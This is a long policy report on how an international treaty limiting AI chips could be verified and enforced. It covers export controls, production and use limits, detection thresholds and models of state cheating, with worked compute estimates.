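# Verifying and enforcing an international treaty on AI chips

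## What an AI chip treaty would be, and what it means to verify one

An AI chip treaty would be an international agreement in which states accept limits on AI chips, the specialised processors that data centres use to train and run AI models. It might limit selling, making or owning the chips, or using them in certain ways. As of December 2026 no such treaty exists. The nearest things to one are unilateral US export controls and a declaration in which ten states promise to cooperate against smuggling. A treaty would require more of its parties than either, since each would give up something valuable while relying on the others' promises, and would want a way to check that those promises were kept. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verification for International AI Governance* that the political feasibility of AI agreements can depend on whether such checks are possible.

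### What AI chips do

A modern AI model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, and a recipe for combining them with whatever a user types in. Training creates or improves the model by repeatedly giving it examples or tasks, measuring how far its output falls short, and adjusting the weights slightly. Inference is running the finished model. Both consist mainly of multiplying and adding numbers, and an AI chip does a huge number of these calculations at once.

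A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one arithmetic operation. The size of a training run is measured in total FLOP, and the speed of a chip in FLOP per second. Nvidia's H100, which went on sale in 2022 and is still the standard point of comparison, peaks at roughly 10^15 FLOP per second at the numerical precision usual in training.

Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so we assume here that an H100 sustains 40 per cent of its peak speed. At that rate, one chip would need 2.5 × 10^11 seconds, or about 7,900 years, to complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP, a round number for illustration. To finish in 100 days, a developer would need about 29,000 H100s, with links fast enough to let them work as one machine. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, estimates that the computation needed to train frontier models (the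 most capable general-purpose ones) has doubled roughly every six months for a decade, which compounds to about a millionfold increase.

Inference can take far fewer chips than training. One copy of a large model can run on a few chips to a few dozen, though a company needs tens of thousands to serve millions of users or run large teams of AI agents. A limit on chips therefore constrains training and large-scale use, but hardly affects someone running a single copied model.

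Data centres mix chips of different makes and ages, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, units of computing capacity equal to one Nvidia H100. A chip twice as fast counts as two. The conversion is a little crude because it is based only on speed. Nvidia's later H200 counts as one H100 because its arithmetic speed is the same, even though it has far more memory, which helps with inference.

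### Why governments look to chips and not to software

A government worried about a rival's AI would ideally examine the rival's models, but nobody yet knows how to do that reliably. The UN Scientific Advisory Board judged that current techniques for interpreting a model's inner workings are inadequate for verifying those workings to another party. It also noted that even developers struggle to establish many properties of their own models.

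Software is also hard to contain. Weights and code are files that anyone with a copy can easily duplicate, and an inspector would find nothing missing. The AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that the United States issued in January 2025, included a licence requirement for exports of certain model weights. In May 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs US export controls on such technology, announced that it would not enforce the scheme. BIS permanently removed the control on weights in November 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's client alert, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

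Chips are easier to control, for several reasons given by the UN Scientific Advisory Board. Frontier AI requires them, and large clusters sit in data centres, which are easier to monitor than data or algorithms. Suppliers can withhold physical objects more easily than ideas, and inspectors can add up computing capacity in agreed units. Production is also concentrated. TSMC of Taiwan makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced AI chips, so verification would need the cooperation of comparatively few firms.

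The same brief also identifies a serious weakness in counting chip shipments. The count will not detect a developer that cannot own chips at home but rents time on chips in another country.

### Export control, supplier policy and treaty

A national export control is a law that a state applies to its own sellers and to foreign firms handling goods or technology that originate there. BIS has expanded its controls on AI chips, unevenly, since October 2022, mainly to keep companies headquartered in China from gaining the capacity to develop frontier models. For some years, Chinese firms could not lawfully buy the best chips but apparently could lease them abroad. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) recounts that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top importers.

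A BIS rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 targets this trade. Its stated purpose is to prevent circumvention "through remote computing arrangements involving data centers in third countries" (BIS, 2026). The rule requires a seller anywhere in the world to have a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre that gives companies headquartered in China or certain other states access to more than a set amount of capacity.

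That amount is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 scores about 990 × 16, or a little under 16,000, so the threshold is about 750 H100s. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) repeats the same figure from the news site TechCrunch. On the assumptions used above, a customer with 750 chips would need more than ten years to complete the 10^26 FLOP run. Data centres that share workloads are counted together, which makes it harder for an operator to stay under the threshold by spreading one customer's chips across several buildings.

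All of this works through the seller. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that an exporter must obtain and keep records of how a foreign data centre checks its customers, and that if the data centre will not supply enough information, the exporter must treat this as a red flag and resolve it before shipping. The buyer supplies the information because it wants the chips, so this leverage weakens once it has them. BIS asserts authority over later changes of use by foreign operators and can threaten to cut off future supply, but neither gives its officers the right to enter a building in another country.

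A country can impose a unilateral control without anyone else's agreement, so it can also change the control whenever its own politics change. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent pushed for months for action of this kind, but sceptical advisers and President Trump's courtship of Xi Jinping slowed it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* (2026). It came out just before Trump left for a summit with Xi.

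A coordinated supplier policy is an agreement among the states that make AI chips, or the equipment to make them, to withhold the same products from the same buyers. It stops firms in one country from selling what firms in another are barred from selling. The state being denied these products has made no commitments under such a policy, so it has no obligation to accept inspections.

A treaty in the full sense binds the restricted state as well as the suppliers. In nuclear diplomacy, members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group agree among themselves on conditions for exports, while states without nuclear weapons that join the Non-Proliferation Treaty accept inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency. If a restricted state gave similar consent under a chip treaty, inspectors could enter AI data centres that a supplier can otherwise observe only from outside, through satellite images,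 intelligence and its own firms' paperwork.

A treaty could also cover chips that the restricted state makes for itself, which a supplier's export controls cannot count. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent said that Chinese buyers have ordered few H200s, the most advanced Nvidia chip that Washington will license for them, because China is trying to build its own supply. He thought that Chinese chips were probably many years behind. The faster they catch up, the less control American export licences give Washington, and the stronger the case for rules that China has accepted.

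But consent would almost certainly have to be mutual. China is unlikely to open its data centres while American ones stay shut, and President Trump has shown little appetite for openness. "I'm not looking to open it up", he told reporters in September 2026, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He was talking about sharing AI progress with China, not about inspections, but an inspection regime would have to overcome the same reluctance.

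### Verification and enforcement

Verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether a party is following the rules. Enforcement means acting to prevent, stop or punish a violation.

Suppose an American firm lawfully sells an AI chip to a data centre in Malaysia, on condition that the chip stays there and serves no Chinese customer above the threshold. Verification would include checking the import record, reading the serial number in the rack and going through the operator's customer list. If the rack is empty, verification can only establish that the chip is missing. Enforcement could then include refusing the operator further licences, prosecuting the people who moved the chip, or restricting trade with a country that tolerated the smuggling.

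Either can fail while the other works. A government may have strong suspicions and not act on them. International Business Times' *Bessent Says Jensen Huang Never Came Up in Trump's China Talks* reports that Bessent complained in November 2026 that the Commerce Department had been slow to restrict suspected Chinese fronts, such as the Singapore-based firm Megaspeed. Or heavy penalties may be available while nobody can tell where the chips went. The operator of the Malaysian chip might also leave it in place and rent it to a forbidden customer. An inspector who reads the serial number will then find everything in order, and only evidence about how the chip is used will expose the violation.

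Malaysia's cooperation is important in this example because its government can order data centres on its territory to disclose information, while Washington can only make disclosure a condition of sale. In November 2026, Malaysia's trade minister said that data centres there would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use, The Vanguard USA reported.

Besides catching violations, verification is meant to deter them and to build confidence by giving complying states a way to prove their compliance, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board. But even basic facts, such as how many chips a state has and where they are, can reveal strategically sensitive information, and a state with nothing illegal to hide may refuse inspectors for that reason alone. Much of the technical work on verification is an attempt to let a state prove one fact about its chips without revealing the rest.

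### The diplomatic position in December 2026

The broadest international commitment so far is the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity, part of Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on technology supply chains. The United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom signed it on 15 November 2026, according to News' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026). The signatories promise to work together against the theft and smuggling of AI technologies that matter for national security, according to VOA, and they plan working groups on security and other subjects.

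As reported, the declaration sets no common limit on chip exports and provides for no inspections, so it is a loose start to a supplier policy. Taiwan, where TSMC has its headquarters, is not among the signatories. The Netherlands, whose company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines, was also absent at the signing, although a US official expected it to join within days, along with Germany, Sweden and the European Commission.

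The United States remained suspicious even of its partners in the group. The BIS rule, issued at almost the same time, imposed new licence requirements on chips going to Singapore and, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes, to the United Arab Emirates, with exceptions for certain buyers. China is not a member, and its foreign ministry spokesperson, Mao Ning, responded by opposing closed and exclusive groupings in AI.

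Washington and Beijing talk about AI on a separate track that excludes chips. In September 2026 Bessent proposed a system for the two governments to alert each other to serious AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that export controls were not up for discussion. The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, confirmed that the proposed discussions did not cover controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, according to Khaama Press. Later that month Trump and Xi agreed to set up the incident channel and a regular dialogue, according to a White House fact sheet cited in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). By mid-November the channel was not yet working.

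According to Bessent, when the two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, they agreed that no major military operation should begin on an AI system's decision alone. China's foreign ministry was vaguer, referring to keeping AI under human control but mentioning no specific limits on military systems, according to *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* on the Czech site Centrum.cz. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *US government says Trump and Xi both believe humans should always be*. The understanding resembles one from 2024, in which President Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Such pledges may have some value as signals, but a chip treaty could not rest on them, because they give neither side anything to inspect.

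### Three views on whether a treaty is verifiable

Some people think existing means of checking, from sales records to satellites and inspectors, would catch enough cheating for states to sign a treaty now and improve the checks later. Others would build and test the verification tools first, because they think a treaty its parties cannot check would reward whoever cheats. Sceptics think no scheme could satisfy rival powers, because neither side will hand over the evidence that would show whether it is complying.

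Experts disagree widely about how hard it would be to build verification mechanisms in or around the chips that could satisfy rival states. The UN Scientific Advisory Board reports estimates ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars, including production at scale, to "total impossibility". Harack and colleagues are closer to the optimists, even though they deliberately make pessimistic assumptions. They conclude that states could verify some AI agreements with existing hardware, and that rules on AI work in data centres could become verifiable within a few years of serious effort. One scheme they describe would need purpose-built verification devices in data centres, plus a separate data centre that both sides had checked and could trust with private computations. They think detailed rules on mobile AI devices in weapons face severe political obstacles.

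People disagree about whether an AI chip treaty can be verified partly because they have different treaties in mind. Someone who calls verification feasible may be thinking of a count of exported chips, while someone who calls it hopeless may be thinking of a limit on what every chip computes.

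## Deciding what the treaty restricts: exports, production, possession or use

A chip treaty could restrict the export of AI chips, their production, who may hold them, or what they may be used to compute. The choice determines what inspectors would have to observe and which governments would have to admit them. Published proposals differ widely, and most combine several kinds of limit.

### Exports, and the ways round them

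Officials verify a limit on exports by tracking sales and shipments. Supplier states can do most of this on their own territory, by examining sellers' order books, stopping cargo at customs and prosecuting staff who lie about a buyer. They need the importing country's consent only to inspect the chips after delivery. That makes an export limit the easiest of the four to adopt. But a restricted state can still get computing power by renting it abroad, making its own chips, or importing the machines to make them.

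American rules long depended on who received a chip. In May 2026, BIS confirmed that subsidiaries of Chinese-headquartered companies, wherever they are located, have needed a licence to buy advanced chips since 2023, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements* (2026). But BIS had advised that its rules did not cover renting out computing capacity, because the customer receives no goods, software or technology, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

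The BIS rule of November 2026 closes this route above a threshold of about 750 H100s. An operator cannot avoid the rule by renting to a middleman, because it also covers customers that train or provide models for companies from the restricted countries, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). According to The National Law Review, an operator that buys chips for local customers and later rents too many of them to a Chinese company needs BIS's authorisation for the change, and data centres that already serve such companies above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence. The rule excludes commercial recommender systems, which pick products or videos to show people, but anyone relying on this exclusion must file with BIS.

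The United States has in effect turned an export control into a limit on use, which it enforces through suppliers rather than inspectors. BIS also now requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it thinks chips are likely to be diverted. Buyers headquartered in the United States don't need the licence, but the model, number and destination of their chips must be reported monthly. The Vanguard USA reports that governments tolerating evasion may face import restrictions.

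Whether BIS has the legal power to do this is unclear. WilmerHale notes that the agency had supported a bill on remote access, apparently because it thought existing law did not go far enough. Congress may settle the question. Maggie Eastland reported in the Business Standard in December 2026 that congressional leaders had agreed to attach the AI OVERWATCH Act to the annual defence bill, and that the act includes provisions against Chinese firms' remote use of advanced chips.

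Rules on sales or rentals do not affect the chips that China makes for itself. The Hudson Institute cites estimates by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that Huawei will produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026, against about 6.89 million from the United States. A B300 is roughly two and a half times as fast as an H100 at training arithmetic, so Huawei's output is roughly 150,000 to 400,000 H100-equivalents. Although this is only one or two per cent of the American figure, it is several times the 29,000 or so needed to complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in 100 days, if the chips can be linked together as well as Nvidia's.

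Huawei's production relies on imported lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon wafers. In 2019, under American pressure, the Netherlands blocked ASML's first sale to China of its most advanced machines, which use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Chinese manufacturers turned to older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines. They bought more than $13 billion worth between 2024 and early 2026, and more than 300 are now thought to be running, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). Engineers can make advanced chips on these machines, including Huawei's Ascend AI chips, by exposing each wafer several times, but this costs more and yields fewer good chips.

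In April 2026, members of both parties in Congress introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act to restrict chipmaking equipment. It would ban the sale of immersion DUV machines, the more capable kind, to anyone in China. According to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*, it also names five Chinese chip companies, including Huawei and its manufacturer SMIC, whose factories could get equipment, spare parts or technical support only under licences that officials would refuse by default.

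Servicing matters because the machines already in China need maintenance. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* explains that American toolmakers are not allowed to service equipment in advanced Chinese factories, but ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron are. The bill would give allied governments 150 days to match the American restrictions. After that, Washington could claim authority over foreign machines that contain US technology. Eastland reported that by early December 2026 leaders had cleared the bill for the same defence package, after replacing a ban on servicing existing scanners with a requirement to get US permission. Congress had not yet passed the package.

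Supporters want these controls in statute because an administration can otherwise get around them by granting licenses. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May 2026, although none had shipped by then and Nvidia has since halted its H200 shipments. Critics of the MATCH Act quoted by IO+ expect Chinese engineers to take apart and copy the machines they have, and Beijing to retaliate by restricting raw materials. Even if the bill works as intended, it will only slow the Chinese factories by depriving them of parts. Outsiders would still have no right to go in and count what the factories make.

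### Production, and the hardwired pause

A limit on production would have to give inspectors the right to find out how many AI chips each factory makes, of what kind, and where they go next. In *How to Catch a GPU*, a study from the Existential Risk Observatory, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) argue that in the worst case governments could halt production altogether, because so few chip factories, packaging plants and makers of specialised memory supply the industry. Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands would have to consent, along with the United States and China. Chips already in service, about 20 million by one count the study cites, would be unaffected.

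A production limit could also apply to the kind of chip rather than the number. In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers at Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and elsewhere proposed a "hardwired pause" of about ten years, during which factories would make inference-only chips instead of chips capable of training frontier models. Two of them, the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, described the plan in *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, published in Nautilus. The new chips would specialise in the operations needed for inference and restrict certain operations needed for training. Manufacturers could also set them up to run only approved models.

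One version is a chip with the approved model's weights built permanently into its circuits. Training adjusts the weights, so such a chip cannot train the model it carries. These chips exist, but they make little commercial sense while a better model soon replaces each one. A pause in AI development would remove that drawback, according to *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA*, an op-ed by Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday that Mint carried in English. Countries could keep profiting from existing models, and internationally governed "scientific preserves" could keep some training-capable chips for declared, open research.

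Inspectors could verify a hardwired pause by checking a chip's design once, at the factory, instead of watching every chip at work for years afterwards. That advantage would come late because, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) stresses, new hardware takes years to design and manufacture, and longer to displace what is already in use. Until then, states would have to find and register the great majority of training-capable chips and check that nobody was training on them, so for its first years the pause would mostly be a limit on possession and use. Fithian concedes that the tools for this are still in development.

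He argues that they need not be very sensitive, because training OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra probably took more than 100,000 chips for four to six months, and an evader would have to pretend for all that time that the chips were doing something else. This is persuasive for runs of that size, but the authors say that more efficient training methods would make cheating easier to hide, and that the length of the pause depends on how fast those methods improve. Inference-only chips leave another, smaller gap. In much current training, a model attempts tasks and learns from graded attempts, and producing the attempts is inference. Unless the new chips could run only approved models, a cheater could use them to produce the attempts and would need fewer training-capable chips for the rest of the work.

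Chips could also be designed to exchange data quickly only within a small, pre-authorised group, so that nobody could assemble thousands into one training cluster. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that chips with this restriction do not yet exist, and that nobody has worked out what speed limit would stop frontier training without hindering legitimate scientific computing. Start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters (individual weights) on machines spread across continents, at ordinary internet speeds. Those models are small, but the method weakens any rule that relies on keeping chips apart.

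### Possession and use

A limit on possession covers old chips as well as new ones. The strictest published version is in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which believes that AI far beyond human ability would probably lead to human extinction. The treaty would bar anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would cover university laboratories and small companies as well as large data centres.

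The figure of sixteen H100s fits the draft's limits on training. Under the assumptions used earlier, that many chips could complete a run of 10^22 FLOP, the threshold for monitoring, in about 18 days, but would need about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP, the threshold for the ban. To enforce such a rule, each government would have to trace chips held by its own companies and citizens, and let others check that it had searched properly. Scher and colleagues expect police and intelligence agencies to do much of the searching.

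Limits on use require giving inspectors the most access, because a chip looks the same from outside whether it is answering customers' questions or training a forbidden model. According to *The Closing Window* (2026), monitoring should ideally distinguish the two without exposing much else, so that inference and small or narrow training runs can continue. If the parties do not trust the monitoring, they could demand to see every computation, or they could switch the chips off and let a rival's inspectors confirm it. Switching the chips off would be far easier to check but would sacrifice all the income from inference.

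Limits on use also give less protection over time if chip production continues. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) considers a plan under which the United States and China would pause frontier development from 2035 to 2040, declare their computing capacity, and let inspectors count chips and audit data centres. Even if both sides complied, their chip stocks would keep growing, so the later a party broke the agreement, the faster it could reach the level at which frontier development had paused. A production limit would slow the growth of these stocks.

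### Where the proposals draw the line

Besides Scher and colleagues' draft, three other proposals from 2025 set specific compute thresholds: one by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*. Koopmanschap and Barten collected the proposals' figures. The conversions to H100s below use the chip's peak speed.

| Proposal | Training banned above | Training licensed or monitored above | Main limits on hardware |
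|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | No more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside monitored sites; caps on chip production |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | No figure | Caps on chip production; export controls on chips and equipment |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | Licence above 10^17 FLOP per second (100 H100s); ban above 10^19 (10,000 H100s) |
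| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | Licence above 10^18 FLOP per second (1,000 H100s); ban above 10^20 (100,000 H100s) |
| Hardwired pause | Frontier training, for about ten years | Declared research in scientific preserves | No new training-capable chips; inference-only chips allowed |

The bans' compute thresholds differ by a factor of a thousand. At the 40 per cent efficiency assumed earlier, a developer would need about 290,000 H100s to complete 10^27 FLOP in 100 days, but only about 290 to complete 10^24. Inspectors would be looking for some of the largest industrial sites in the world under the higher threshold, but for equipment that fits in a few shipping containers under the lower one.

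The lower limit would also stop work that is already common. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, whose weights anyone could download in 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24 FLOP. People could keep using these models but couldn't train new ones on that scale. The draft also bans using more than 10^23 FLOP to train an existing model further.

Scher and colleagues chose such low figures because nobody knows how large a training run has to be to produce something dangerous, and they think setting the limit too high would be a much worse mistake than setting it too low. *AI breakout time* adds another argument for a low limit. AI models already help develop their successors, so progress should speed up as models get closer to a dangerous capability. If a pause began at a high threshold, cheaters would have less progress left to make and would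 make it faster. This argument is plausible now that AI does a growing share of AI research, but it doesn't establish a specific limit.

Any fixed threshold would also allow more capable models over time, because researchers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same computation. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP in 2030 would probably be better than one trained with 10^24 FLOP in 2025. The draft therefore restricts research as well as chips. The parties would prohibit work that advances AI towards superintelligence or threatens the treaty's verification methods, and would check this through interviews and whistleblowers. Researchers' ideas are much harder to inspect than data centres, but without such a rule the parties would have to keep lowering the threshold and monitor smaller and smaller groups of chips.

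### Three tasks for the inspectors

Koopmanschap and Barten identify three tasks that the parties face whatever limits they choose: keeping chips in monitored sites within the rules, bringing new chips under monitoring as factories make them, and finding chips that already exist outside the system. If the parties fail at any one of these, a state could break the treaty however well they do the others. For example, monitoring every declared data centre perfectly would achieve little if a state had 50,000 chips in a hidden one.

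Koopmanschap and Barten sorted the measures in eight proposals by task. Four of the eight are the 2025 proposals in the table, and the rest are studies of verification methods, including Harack and colleagues' report. The proposals focus mostly on chips already under monitoring. Seven of the eight would use on-site inspectors, for instance, but only two would cap chip production. Al Ramiah and colleagues and Aguirre include no measure for finding hidden chips. Only Scher and colleagues would require owners to gather their chips into monitored sites, and Koopmanschap and Barten's own scheme depends on that step.

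These counts are a rough guide. A paper about monitoring methods, for example, may leave out production caps because they were not its subject. Still, only Scher and colleagues' draft would stop countries outside the treaty from renting computing power in the cloud, even though American officials found the same kind of gap serious enough to write the November rule. If a treaty counted every chip in its members' data centres but did not restrict who rented them, a non-member could train a frontier model on the members' hardware.

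Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as the threshold falls, because small sites look like ordinary buildings. They think the other two tasks are technically manageable today. But they set aside legal, commercial and sovereignty obstacles, and do not consider how the United States and China would check each other. These issues may well be the main difficulty with production and use limits, since both require a government to let a rival's inspectors into its most valuable factories and data centres.

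### Narrow rules against broad ones

Narrow rules tend to expand, as US export controls have. The United States began by restricting chip sales to China, then had to deal with overseas subsidiaries and rented computing power, and may soon restrict older chipmaking machines and their maintenance. At each step it needed more cooperation from companies and governments outside its control, such as Malaysian data centre operators and the Dutch government. A treaty limited to exports would be easy to sign, but it would probably come under the same pressure to expand, and its parties would have to renegotiate it for each expansion.

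The broadest rules address these evasions, but they require very large sacrifices. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their treaty would give up beneficial AI capabilities, end the American lead, impose costs on industry and financial markets, and risk exposing sensitive information to inspectors. They also say that the political will for it does not exist, and they outline stages leading up to the full agreement. A state that thinks the danger is remote has little reason to accept such losses. Even this treaty still relies on finding hidden chips, so it may seem too weak to a state that is as worried as Scher and colleagues are.

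Between these extremes, tracking new chips from the factory probably offers the most control for the least intrusion. It involves few sites and makes the other tasks easier. Koopmanschap and Barten note that if every new chip goes into a monitored site, the parties need to search for hidden chips only once, when the treaty begins. Each year without tracking adds millions of chips that they would then have to find.

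## Deciding how much cheating must be caught, and how soon

No inspection regime catches every violation. Inspectors can make only so many visits, instruments miss faint signals, and a state that means to cheat will do so where the checks are weakest. The parties must therefore decide how much undetected cheating they can accept. *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with active interrogation* (2026), a study of how spacecraft could look for nuclear warheads in orbit, says that every regime has to choose how large a violation it should detect, with what probability, and within what time. The study uses a 90 per cent chance of finding a single warhead in a whole constellation of satellites. It warns that extreme choices usually lead to very poor performance or enormous costs.

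For AI chips, the standard might be a 90 per cent chance of detecting a secret training run of 10^26 FLOP within 60 days of its start. American officials have traditionally used a looser standard, the Baker-Nitze test. According to the New Paradigms Forum's *Challenges of Knowing and Not Knowing*, the test requires the United States to be able to detect militarily significant violations early enough to respond, but does not require certainty. The amount of error allowed depends on what is being limited, since a few extra missiles among thousands would hardly matter but a country's first nuclear weapon would.

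The detection probability the parties choose has to hold for every way of cheating. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that a regime's chance of catching a violation is roughly that of its weakest part, because a rational cheater will choose the route least likely to be detected.

### When cheating does not pay

Let G be what a state gains by cheating undetected, L what it loses if caught, and p the chance of detection, with gains and losses measured against honest compliance. Cheating does not pay when

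p × L > (1 − p) × G,

which is the same as p > G / (G + L). If the gain and the loss are equal, inspectors need a better than even chance of catching the cheat. If the gain is nine times the loss, p must exceed 0.9, and if the loss is nine times the gain, anything above 0.1 will do.

In an example from the economic model in *Agreements Have a Clock*, a state gets 2.5 arbitrary units from complying with a pause on frontier AI, 3.2 from cheating successfully, and 1.0 if its rival finds out in time and resumes the race. The gain from cheating, G, is therefore 0.7 and the loss from being caught, L, is 1.5, so a 32 per cent chance of timely detection is enough to deter cheating. But a state that cheated anyway would succeed 68 per cent of the time. Cutting that to 10 per cent would take six times as much monitoring, which is more than three times what either side would be willing to fund in the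 example. So deterring a government that calculates as the model assumes may take far less monitoring than protecting against one that miscalculates. The payoffs are illustrative, and the paper concedes that it has no evidence to guide the most important ones, the values of survival and of strategic control.

People who disagree about verification often disagree about G, the gain from cheating. A government that expects a few months' lead in AI to bring lasting dominance will estimate G to be very high, and may accept almost any risk of being caught. Monitoring can reduce G as well as raise p, the chance of being caught. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that verification would make it harder for a defector to build a large lead, which makes defecting less valuable.

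L depends on what other states do after they find a violation. If they do nothing, L is zero and no amount of detection will deter cheating. Discussing nuclear abolition, the Carnegie Endowment (2010) judged enforcement harder than verification, because even with perfect verification, other states would still have to deter and defeat a state that chose to break the rules. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, draws on experience of policing money laundering to propose that an AI pact should similarly aim to make cheating detectable and harmful enough to the cheater that complying is the rational choice.

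### Catching it in time

The other condition is that detecting a violation and responding to it must together take less time than the violation itself. At the efficiency assumed earlier, an H100 performs about 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second. A training run of 10^24 FLOP would therefore take about 29 days on 1,000 H100s, and a run of 10^27 FLOP would take about 289 days on 100,000. The table gives other combinations, assuming that the chips work together without further losses.

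| Size of training run | 1,000 H100s | 10,000 H100s | 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 29 days | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10^25 FLOP | 289 days | 29 days | 3 days |
| 10^26 FLOP | 8 years | 289 days | 29 days |
| 10^27 FLOP | 79 years | 8 years | 289 days |

If governments need 10 days to weigh the evidence and stop a 29-day run, inspectors have 19 days to find the run. They would have to visit every suitable site at least every 19 days, even if no visit ever missed a violation. For the 289-day run, with 60 days set aside for a response, two visits a year would be enough. Surprise visits would stop a cheater from hiding evidence before a known date, but random gaps between visits are sometimes long. To have a 90 per cent chance of at least one visit in time, inspectors would need to come about every eight days on average for the 29-day run and about every hundred days for the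 289-day run.

The operator of a large declared data centre, with 100,000 chips already in place for lawful work, could complete a 10^24 FLOP run overnight, and no schedule of visits would catch it in time. A treaty with a threshold that low would need continuous records of what the chips in large centres are doing. Periodic visits suit high thresholds, and sites with few chips relative to the size of the forbidden run.

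Inspectors might still find evidence after a training run has finished, and the fear of punishment might deter the cheater. But the finished model would still exist, probably in several copies. In *Proving the Negative*, an article on lessons from arms control for limiting AI, Daley (2026) says that a regime provides "information, not a warning" if it detects a run only after it has finished.

The time available to detect cheating may also shrink while a treaty is in force. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, a country that begins six months behind the leader and cheats from the first day of a pause needs 12 months to catch up. If the stock of chips keeps growing, the same country needs only 8.6 months if it starts cheating a year into the pause, and 5.7 months if it starts after two years. A rule requiring inspectors to detect cheating within a year might therefore look adequate at signing. But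 a year later, inspectors could find a secret programme after ten months, within the rule's deadline but after the country had already caught up.

In the model's main example, the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than the agreement is worth after about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends those 19 months to almost 32, while a two-month delay in responding cuts them to about 11. Closely matched rivals have less time from the start. A follower with as much computing power as the leader, but still six months behind, catches up in 4.4 months, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. The dates depend on invented payoffs, but the direction of these effects seems right, and it suggests that the parties should set a date for revising the standard or stop adding chips.

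### Access that reassures and access that exposes

If more monitoring makes cheating less attractive, it is not obvious why states don't simply agree to as much as they need. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, answer that the access which shows a state is complying also shows its rival where it is weak. In their model, one state might arm secretly while another watches. The first state will keep to a deal if

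δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k.

λ is the chance that a period of secret arming succeeds, τ is the chance that the watcher detects an effort that has not yet succeeded, and k is the cost of the effort. S is the benefit of the deal, which the cheater forfeits once exposed. W − V is how much better off the cheater would be newly armed than caught and punished, and δ discounts future payoffs. The left side is the expected loss from cheating and the right side is the expected gain, so this is a fuller version of the condition above.

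The inequality sets a minimum for τ, which Coe and Vaynman call the transparency requirement. This minimum is always below certainty, because both states are better off with the deal than without it. If inspections revealed nothing except compliance, some level of monitoring would always work. But inspectors also learn about bases, factories and weaknesses. This sets a maximum for τ, above which the watching state would do better to use that knowledge to attack or build up its own arms than to keep the deal. When the minimum is above the maximum, no deal is possible, even between states that would both prefer one.

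Coe and Vaynman find this pattern in several periods. Iraq obstructed inspectors in the 1990s because it believed the United States would use what they saw to help overthrow Saddam Hussein, although it had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996. Between the world wars, the most successful limits covered large warships, which rivals could count through espionage. Most Cold War agreements likewise covered arms that each side could monitor from outside. These are historical interpretations, not controlled tests, but they fit the documents on nuclear testing described below.

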